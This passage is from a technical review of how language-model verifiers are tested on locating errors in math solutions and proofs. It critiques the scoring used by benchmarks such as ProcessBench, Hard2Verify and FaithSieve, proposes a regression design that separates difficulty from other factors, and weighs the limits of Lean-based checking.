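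Scores below chance could be the result of models numbering the steps differently from the benchmark. ProcessBench counts from zero, so a model that counts from one would be marked wrong whenever it found the right step. In one of the study's examples, a solution for tan 315° claims that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, and the benchmark places the error in step 2. GPT-4 quoted the same claim, correctly explained why it was wrong, and called it step 3, as a model counting from one would. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to locate the error exactly. Numbering does not explain every failure, however, because in another of their examples GPT-4 was three steps off and named a different mistake.

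The solve rates on MATH also look wrong. GPT-5 supposedly solved 30.5% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a far weaker model, solves 83.6% of the full MATH test set. The answer checker probably failed to recognise equivalent forms of the same answer. If so, the models solved some of the problems in the "not solved" column.

These faults affect how the gaps between the solved and unsolved groups can be interpreted. The models received almost no credit on flawed solutions, so nearly all their credit came from accepting correct ones. Such acceptances make up about 95% of GPT-4's right verdicts on GSM8K. The gaps could therefore exist only because the problems GPT-4 solved were more likely to come with a correct solution. On MATH, this alone would produce GPT-4's results if 82% of the problems it solved and 21% of those it did not solve came with correct solutions. That split is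 plausible, because problems that are easy for GPT-4 are usually also easy for the models that wrote the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared difficulty may account for some of the association. They give two examples in which GPT-4 failed to solve a problem but judged a solution to it correctly. In both, the solution had no errors, so a verifier that accepted everything would have judged both correctly. A sounder test would correct the numbering, regrade the answers, and compare verification on solved and unsolved problems, separately for flawed and correct solutions.

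#### Comparing verification rates with solve rates

Pandit and colleagues claim that verifying tends to be easier than solving, based on results for individual steps. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own Hard2Verify solutions. For most solutions, the share of steps the model judged correctly (the verification rate) was higher than the share it had written correctly (the solve rate).

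Some algebra shows how little a point above that line requires. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and r the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The verification rate is

v = s·a + (1 − s)·r.

As noted earlier, passing every step unread makes v equal to s. In general,

v − s = (1 − s)·r − s·(1 − a).

The point lies above the line whenever the verifier rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. This can happen even when the verifier misses nearly all the errors. Across all of Hard2Verify, where 58% of steps are correct, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of correct steps but rejected only 10.1% of wrong ones. Its verification rate works out to 61%, three percentage points above the line.

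When most steps in a solution are wrong, a verifier can get a verification rate above the solve rate without reading the solution. If 20% of the steps are correct, tossing a coin gives a verification rate of 50% on average, and rejecting every step gives 80%. Such solutions are common because Hard2Verify counts every step that builds on an error as wrong. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at the third step and every later step builds on the mistake. A verifier that accepted the first six steps and rejected the last four would judge six steps correctly. Its verification rate would be 60%, three times the solve rate, even though it put the first error at the seventh step instead of the third.

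The share of correct steps also overstates how well a model solves problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct. The comparison therefore does not show that models can check problems they cannot solve. It would be much more informative to plot each model's accuracy at locating the first wrong step against its own solve rate, measured in separate attempts at each problem.

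### A design that isolates difficulty

A better study would draw the same number of flawed solutions from each of a fixed set of generators at every level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' filter is a good model, but it keeps only problems that every generator solves at least once and fails at least once, which removes hard and easy problems. A generator that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so keeping hard problems would take many more attempts.

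The researchers would then match solutions on the number of steps and the position of the first error. Experts would sort errors into two broad kinds, those a checker can test from what is written and those where something is missing. Zheng and colleagues considered a finer classification intractable, but two independent experts could probably agree on this one often enough to be useful. Each level should include both older public problems and new ones that could not have been in the verifier's training data. New experts should also relabel the solutions without seeing the original labels.

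Exact matching on everything would leave few solutions, so a regression can adjust for what remains. For one verifier reading flawed solutions, a suitable model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁D + β₂ log n + β₃k + β₄W + β₅E + β₆L + g + t + u,

where p is the probability that it locates the first error and the other terms are:

- D: the problem's difficulty, such as the log odds that a separate pool of models fails to solve it
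- n and k: the number of steps and the position of the first error
- W: 1 if the final answer is wrong, 0 if it is right
- E: 1 if the problem was public before the verifier's training data ended, 0 otherwise
- L: the share of the new experts who agree with the label
- g and t: a separate adjustment for each generator and each kind of error
- u: a random adjustment for each problem, because solutions to the same problem are not independent

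The coefficient β₁ measures how fast location accuracy falls with difficulty when the other terms stay the same. A second regression, on correct solutions, would model the probability of acceptance and omit k, W and t.

The same scale allows a comparison with solving. If α₁ is the coefficient of D in a regression for whether the verifier solves the problem, then β₁/α₁ is 1 when the ability to locate errors declines as fast as the ability to solve, and 0 when it does not decline at all. For a PRM, α₁ would come from the starting model's attempts. A rough estimate from the PRMs' unadjusted location scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench puts the ratio at about 0.2 for the PRM trained on human labels and 0.7 for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels from the 860,000 solutions. The regression would show whether those ratios change when generators, length and the other factors are held constant.

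An invented example shows how an apparent effect of difficulty can vanish. A verifier reads 200 flawed solutions to easy problems and 200 to hard ones:

| Errors located (invented data) | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Visible slips | 144 of 180 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Missing cases | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| All errors | 152 of 200 (76%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |

Overall location accuracy falls by 20 points from easy to hard problems, more than four times the standard error, so the result would look solid. In a regression with difficulty alone, the odds of locating an error on a hard problem are 0.40 times those on an easy one. When the regression also includes the kind of error, that ratio becomes exactly 1. The verifier is as good at finding each kind of error on hard problems as on easy ones, but the hard problems have six times as many missing-case errors.

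This verifier would still do worse on hard problems in practice. If harder problems lead models to leave out more cases, difficulty makes checking harder partly by changing the kind of error, and adjusting for the kind of error removes that part of the effect. The same is true of solution length. Generator choice, faulty labels and exposure in training, by contrast, depend largely on how researchers built the benchmark and trained the verifier. A study should therefore report two estimates of β₁. The first, adjusted only for generators, labels and exposure, would show how much worse checking gets on harder problems. The second, adjusted for all of these factors, would show whether a similar error in a similar solution is harder to find when the problem is harder.

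Researchers could run part of this analysis on ProcessBench now, because it records the generator, the steps, the error's position and whether the final answer is right. Four of its generators, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote flawed solutions in every tier: 89 for GSM8K, 284 for MATH, 364 for OlympiadBench and 405 for Omni-MATH. Testing verifiers on these solutions alone would remove the shift towards larger models. With 89 solutions, a location accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about five points, so the test could detect a fall like GPT-4o's 25 points but not a fall of five or ten.

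## Checking olympiad and research proofs

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so the solution has no final answer to compare with a key. A critic model can catch many flawed ProcessBench solutions by comparing answers, but it can't do this for proofs. Pandit and colleagues class 78.5% of the solutions in Hard2Verify as responses to open-ended problems, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

The standard for a correct step is also higher, because a true statement counts as an error if the solution has not justified it. A checker therefore has to judge both whether each claim is true and whether the argument so far establishes it.

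### How Hard2Verify marks a proof

The 80 problems come from ten competitions, including the Putnam and the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and all became public in 2024 or 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. After discarding unusable responses, Pandit and colleagues had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Their published rates imply that 42 are fully correct and 158 are flawed.

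Of the 52 annotators who checked the solutions, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software and language models. Each solution went through one round of grading and three of review. This took about two and a half hours per solution on average, and more than 500 hours in total.

A missing case has no obvious position in a solution, so the location of the error is partly a convention. Annotators mark the step that states an intermediate result if the proof of that result omits a case, and the last step if the proof as a whole omits one. A verifier that detected the omission but marked the step where the case analysis began would get no credit for locating it.

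One step in a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 has two kinds of gap. The step considers numbers α that are not even integers and writes them as m + β, but covers only odd m with β between 2/3 and 1. The annotators objected that this omits even m with β between 0 and 1/3, such as α = 2.1. They also objected that the step uses a theorem about evenly spread sequences without giving the estimate it needs. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. A checker could find the missing case by trying a number, but the second objection depends on how much detail a proof must give.

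The verifiers received only part of the annotators' standard. Their prompts define a wrong step as one that contains an error, contradicts what came before or builds on an earlier mistake. Under the annotators' guidelines, unfounded leaps and missing cases also count as wrong. The verifiers may therefore have accepted some gaps because they were using a more lenient definition. Running the same models with the annotators' guidelines would show how many gaps this explains.

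### Missed and misplaced errors in proofs

Pandit and colleagues asked for the first error in two ways. In the first prompt, they asked for a single step number, as in ProcessBench. In the second, they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected step as the answer. The last four columns below combine the published rates for the second prompt to separate the flawed solutions by outcome.

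| Critic | Location score, one number | Location score, every step | Correct solutions accepted | Errors located | Errors misplaced | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 85.7% | 67.7% | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 | 88.1% | 51.3% | 28.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 | 81.0% | 51.3% | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 | 90.5% | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.8% |
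| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 97.6% | 24.1% | 34.8% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 7.3 | 97.6% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 83.5% |

The weak critics tend to pass nearly every step, and Llama-3.3-70B is an extreme case. With the first prompt, it accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but located only two of the 158 errors. It scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 rejected almost all the flawed solutions, so most of its failures came from picking the wrong step as the first error.

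The results for gpt-oss-120B suggest that errors in these proofs are harder to detect as well as to locate. The model missed under 1% of errors on OlympiadBench, where Wu and colleagues combined eight reviews, and 20.3% on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's stronger generators and stricter labels might explain the extra misses, but greater leniency doesn't, because the model's acceptance rate was almost the same on both benchmarks.

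Asking for a verdict on every step helped the strongest models most. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10.3 points, but Seed-OSS-36B lost 11.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a capable model inspect each step more closely. Changing the prompt can shift a model's score by more than the difference between many pairs of models.

#### The 50% line for random guessing

Pandit and colleagues describe some verifiers as worse than random guessing, which they define as scoring 50% on both correct and flawed solutions. That baseline is right for accepting or rejecting a whole solution but far too high for locating an error, where a random guess has to pick one step from an average of 9.3.

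As on OlympiadBench, choosing evenly among the steps and "no error" would be right only about 10% of the time. Answering "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise picking a step at random would do slightly better, accepting 25% of correct solutions and locating about 8% of errors, for a score of 12. A guesser who knew where errors usually fall could score higher, but still well below 50.

The correction matters most for PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, about three times the score of the guesser above, though Pandit and colleagues call this significantly below random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B did score below chance, because it almost never named a step.

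The PRM's fall from 78.3 on ProcessBench is still large, but the new score is imprecise. The researchers used 100 solutions to set its threshold and seem to have scored it on the other 100, since its published rates match 10 of 18 correct solutions and 23 of 82 flawed ones. With only 18 correct solutions, its acceptance rate has a standard error of about 12 points.

### Checking for longer or checking again

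More computation helps a verifier if it goes into one long check. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. They also tried to match the smaller model's gain by taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 of its low-effort checks, but voting made almost no difference.

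Their explanation is that each step depends on the ones before it. The voting rule may also be a cause. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps.

Suppose a verifier notices a certain error in 25% of independent runs. With eight runs, the chance that more than half flag the error is only 3%, but the chance that at least one does is 90%. Counting a single flag as an error also causes more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, the eight runs together will flag 22% of them, and only 11% of correct nine-step solutions will pass. Repetition can therefore raise either location accuracy or the acceptance rate for correct solutions, depending on the rule for combining runs,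 and a paper that reports only one of these doesn't show the loss in the other.

### Whether proof checking needs a frontier model

If checking is much easier than solving, a small model should be able to check proofs it could not write. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The proofs came from three olympiad-level sets that experts had graded. The models received no reference solution and gave one verdict on each whole proof.

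Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a model accepts correct proofs and rejects flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models scored lower than the frontier models mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The open models were also up to about 25% less likely to repeat their verdict when they checked the same proof three times.

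The choice of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model. One strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which a verifier passes a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may supply a missing justification itself without mentioning that the proof lacked one. The second failure complicates the idea that better solvers make better checkers, because a model can only fail this way if it is able to fill the gap.

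One of their prompts uses this habit to find errors by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed repairs. They combined twelve calls using specialised prompts of this kind, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one of the test sets from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models. All four open models improved, although the researchers had tuned the prompts on only one of them.

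They conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. They compare twelve calls to a small model with one call to a large one, which is reasonable if the twelve calls cost less. But the models only had to judge whole proofs, and small models lag further behind when they have to find the error. In Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 for accepting or rejecting whole solutions and GPT-5 scored 89.5, a gap of 6 points. When the same outputs were scored on identifying the first wrong step, the gap was 18 points.

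### Checking single steps in Lean

A proof assistant could in principle replace this kind of judgement. Lean, the one that most recent work uses, is a program that accepts a theorem only if the submitted proof follows from its rules. It can't read an ordinary proof, so someone has to translate the claims first. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that does this for selected steps:

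1. A language model splits each written step into single inferences, under instructions not to repair anything.
2. For each inference, it records what the proof has established so far and what it still has to prove.
3. It rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. The system picks the earliest one above 0.6, along with up to six inferences before it.
4. It turns these inferences into explicit claims. A simple program checks any that are pure arithmetic.
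5. The model translates the other claims into Lean, and a separate check compares each translation with the original.
6. A proof-search program tries for up to ten minutes to prove the claim or, if it looks wrong, to refute it.
7. The system names the earliest written step with reliable evidence against it. Without such evidence, the language model decides from everything collected.

In one example, a solution correctly derives 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 but then gives a = 4/3. The system translated these equations into Lean as assumptions and proved that a is not 4/3. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Wang and colleagues' printed explanation of the example contains an arithmetic error, giving 30a = 24 and a = 4/5. A formal proof guarantees only its formal statement, so the Lean proof that a is not 4/3 remains valid despite the error in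 the explanation.

#### Gains over direct checking

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level proofs. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the share of proofs judged exactly right rose from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad set and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university set. Their counts also show where the gains came from:

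| Proofs and verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Errors located | Errors misplaced | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | 78.4% | 67.5% | 28.4% | 4.1% |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 90.8% | 74.1% | 21.8% | 4.1% |
| University, GPT-5.4 alone | 83.1% | 60.0% | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| University, FaithSieve | 93.1% | 68.6% | 22.9% | 8.6% |

FaithSieve missed as many flawed olympiad proofs as GPT-5.4 did alone, and two more flawed university proofs. It improved on GPT-5.4 by accepting more correct proofs and locating errors more accurately. It judged 32 more olympiad proofs exactly right. On balance, 19 of these were correct proofs that GPT-5.4 alone had rejected, and 13 were flawed proofs whose errors it located more accurately.

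Lean supplied only part of the improvement. A version that split the proof and reviewed the pieces in words, without formal checking, got 73.4% of the olympiad proofs exactly right. A version that kept Lean but judged whole written steps got 60.9%, worse than GPT-5.4 alone. For a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, splitting the proof raised the figure from 53.7% to 71.1%, and the complete system added only 3 more points.

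*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) offers a possible reason why splitting helps. In its tests, models often wrote proofs containing invalid steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone.

The direct check was a weak baseline, though, because it could answer only "correct" or a step number, and on the university set it was limited to 64 output tokens. The results for gpt-oss show how much a verifier can gain from reasoning at length. Five votes, or two critics with an adjudicator, raised GPT-5.4's university result only from 75.0% to 76.0%, but a single long check would be the more relevant comparison. In a test of token use, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as the direct check.

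#### Proving a broader claim than the step makes

Formal checking can miss a wrong step if the prover checks several steps as a single claim. Suppose a solution goes from "n² is divisible by 4" to "n is divisible by 4" to "n is even." The first inference is wrong, since n could be 2. But n is even whenever n² is divisible by 4, so a prover given that claim would prove it by another route.

Splitting the proof is meant to prevent this, but the model may change the argument in the process. Two experts examined 50 of these decompositions and judged that 43 preserved the first error. In the other seven, the system could check every claim correctly and still misidentify the first error.

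Even a faithful split does not solve the problem of missing justification. If a solution states a true lemma without proof, Lean may prove the lemma and so fill the gap, much as the language models did in the study by Naik and colleagues. This shows that the lemma is true but not that the solution justified it, so an annotator following the Hard2Verify guidelines could still mark the step wrong.

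#### Mistranslating the step

The other danger is that the Lean statement means something different from the original. If a solution concludes x = 3 from x² = 9 alone, the step is wrong, because x could be −3. A translation that added the assumption x > 0 would make the claim provable and hide the error. If the solution did state that assumption and the translation dropped it, a sound step would look false.

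Wang and colleagues have a language model score each translation on three measures between 0 and 1. P measures how well it preserves the assumptions, C how well it preserves the conclusion, and H covers other features, such as the direction of an implication. The combined score is

S = √(P · C) · H.

A zero on any measure makes S zero, so accurate assumptions cannot compensate for an entirely wrong conclusion. When the researchers loosened this filter, the share of olympiad proofs judged exactly right fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the share for GPT-5.4 alone.

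The filter is also unreliable. Two experts compared 135 translations with the original claims and judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The filter accepted 105 of the faithful ones and 13 of the unfaithful ones. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial, and others had added assumptions or weakened conclusions.

### Whether formal checking gets less reliable with difficulty

Harder mathematics could make both failures more common. A terse research argument may leave more unstated inferences between two lines, which makes it harder to split faithfully. It may also use concepts missing from Lean's library, which makes it harder to translate.

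If mistranslation became more common, the filter's approval would be less reliable even if its error rates stayed the same. In the experts' sample, 11% of the translations that the filter accepted were unfaithful. At the same error rates, that share would be 42% if half of all translations were unfaithful.

Some failures leave the result inconclusive rather than wrong. If the filter rejects a translation or the search runs out of time, the language model has to rely on other evidence. On harder proofs, the system might therefore work more like ordinary judgement by a language model, while using much more compute.

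Wang and colleagues give no results by level of difficulty, but they do divide the university proofs by area:

| Area | Proofs | Exactly right, GPT-5.4 alone | Exactly right, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | 40 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Abstract algebra | 40 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Real analysis | 50 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Topology | 20 | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| Convex optimization | 20 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
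| Convex analysis | 30 | 50.0% | 60.0% |

FaithSieve helped at least as much in topology and real analysis, where GPT-5.4 had struggled, as it did in algebra. This is mild evidence that its advantage persists on harder material. But the gain in topology was only three proofs, and the 95% confidence interval for FaithSieve's result in convex analysis runs from 42% to 75%. In eight of its twelve failures there, it placed the error at the wrong step.

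The areas also differ in how well Lean's library covers them, so they are a poor substitute for levels of difficulty. The olympiad set leaves out geometry and combinatorics, which Wang and colleagues say require diagrams, counting models and other special encodings. A proper test would group proofs by solve rate and have experts count the unfaithful splits and translations in each group.

#### Lean as a source of step labels

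The same limits apply to using Lean to label data for PRMs or benchmarks. Refuting a faithful translation of a step is strong evidence that the step is wrong. Failing to find a proof or refutation is no evidence either way, and finding a proof does not show that the solution gave enough justification. Lean is therefore better suited to labelling false claims than missing arguments, and a PRM trained only on its labels might learn to ignore gaps.

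Writing the proofs in a formal language from the start removes the need for translation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use simple languages for logic and equations, in which a program can identify the first substantive error. Their benchmark includes a proof-checking task with an ordinary and a harder version, so it can vary difficulty without expert labels. But the proofs contain almost no mathematics, and a verifier never has to decide whether an informal argument is detailed enough.

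### Proofs at research level

First Proof collects problems from mathematicians' own research that frontier models could not solve when the organisers released them. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 solutions, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one. Barkallah and colleagues turned some of these reports into FirstProofGradingBench. They dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 errors in total.

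Each error is labeled with the exact passage and a description of what is wrong. A verifier gets credit only if its reason matches that description, which is a stricter test than naming the step. However, it has to find every error, not just the first.

Barkallah and colleagues propose a verifier that splits a proof into blocks but keeps them in ordinary language. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them, and a language model checks it separately. In an olympiad solution, this exposed a misuse of an earlier result. The result was that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used it as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no number together with its negative but has members of both signs. The method avoids translation into Lean, but rewriting the proof as blocks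 can still change the argument, and a language model still gives the verdict.

With GPT-5.5, one run of this method found 66% of the referees' errors, and 77% of its objections matched one of them. Checking the original proof directly found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the objections matched. The referees identified only 24 errors, so the two methods differ by about three, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports and decided which objections matched, so any weakness it has could affect the labels, the checking and the scoring.

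Extra runs of the direct check found almost no new errors, apparently because GPT-5.5 missed the same ones each time. By contrast, pooling eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini had found most of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. If this holds in a larger sample, repeating the check will help least on the proofs that most need checking. The two tests used different models and prompts, so difficulty is only one possible explanation for the difference.

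A larger set from the same researchers contains 100 mathematics papers whose authors later reported 109 errors. With eight pooled runs of either the direct check or the block method, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, compared with around 10% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. The block method found more of the errors in the papers than the direct check did.

Part of that gap comes from how the sets count errors. Hard2Verify also counts the steps that build on a mistake, so a verifier that misses the first error can still get credit for flagging its consequences. The papers are also longer, and their errors are ones the authors missed when checking their work before posting. Scoring only the first wrong step in Hard2Verify, with the same eight runs, would show how much of the gap remains.
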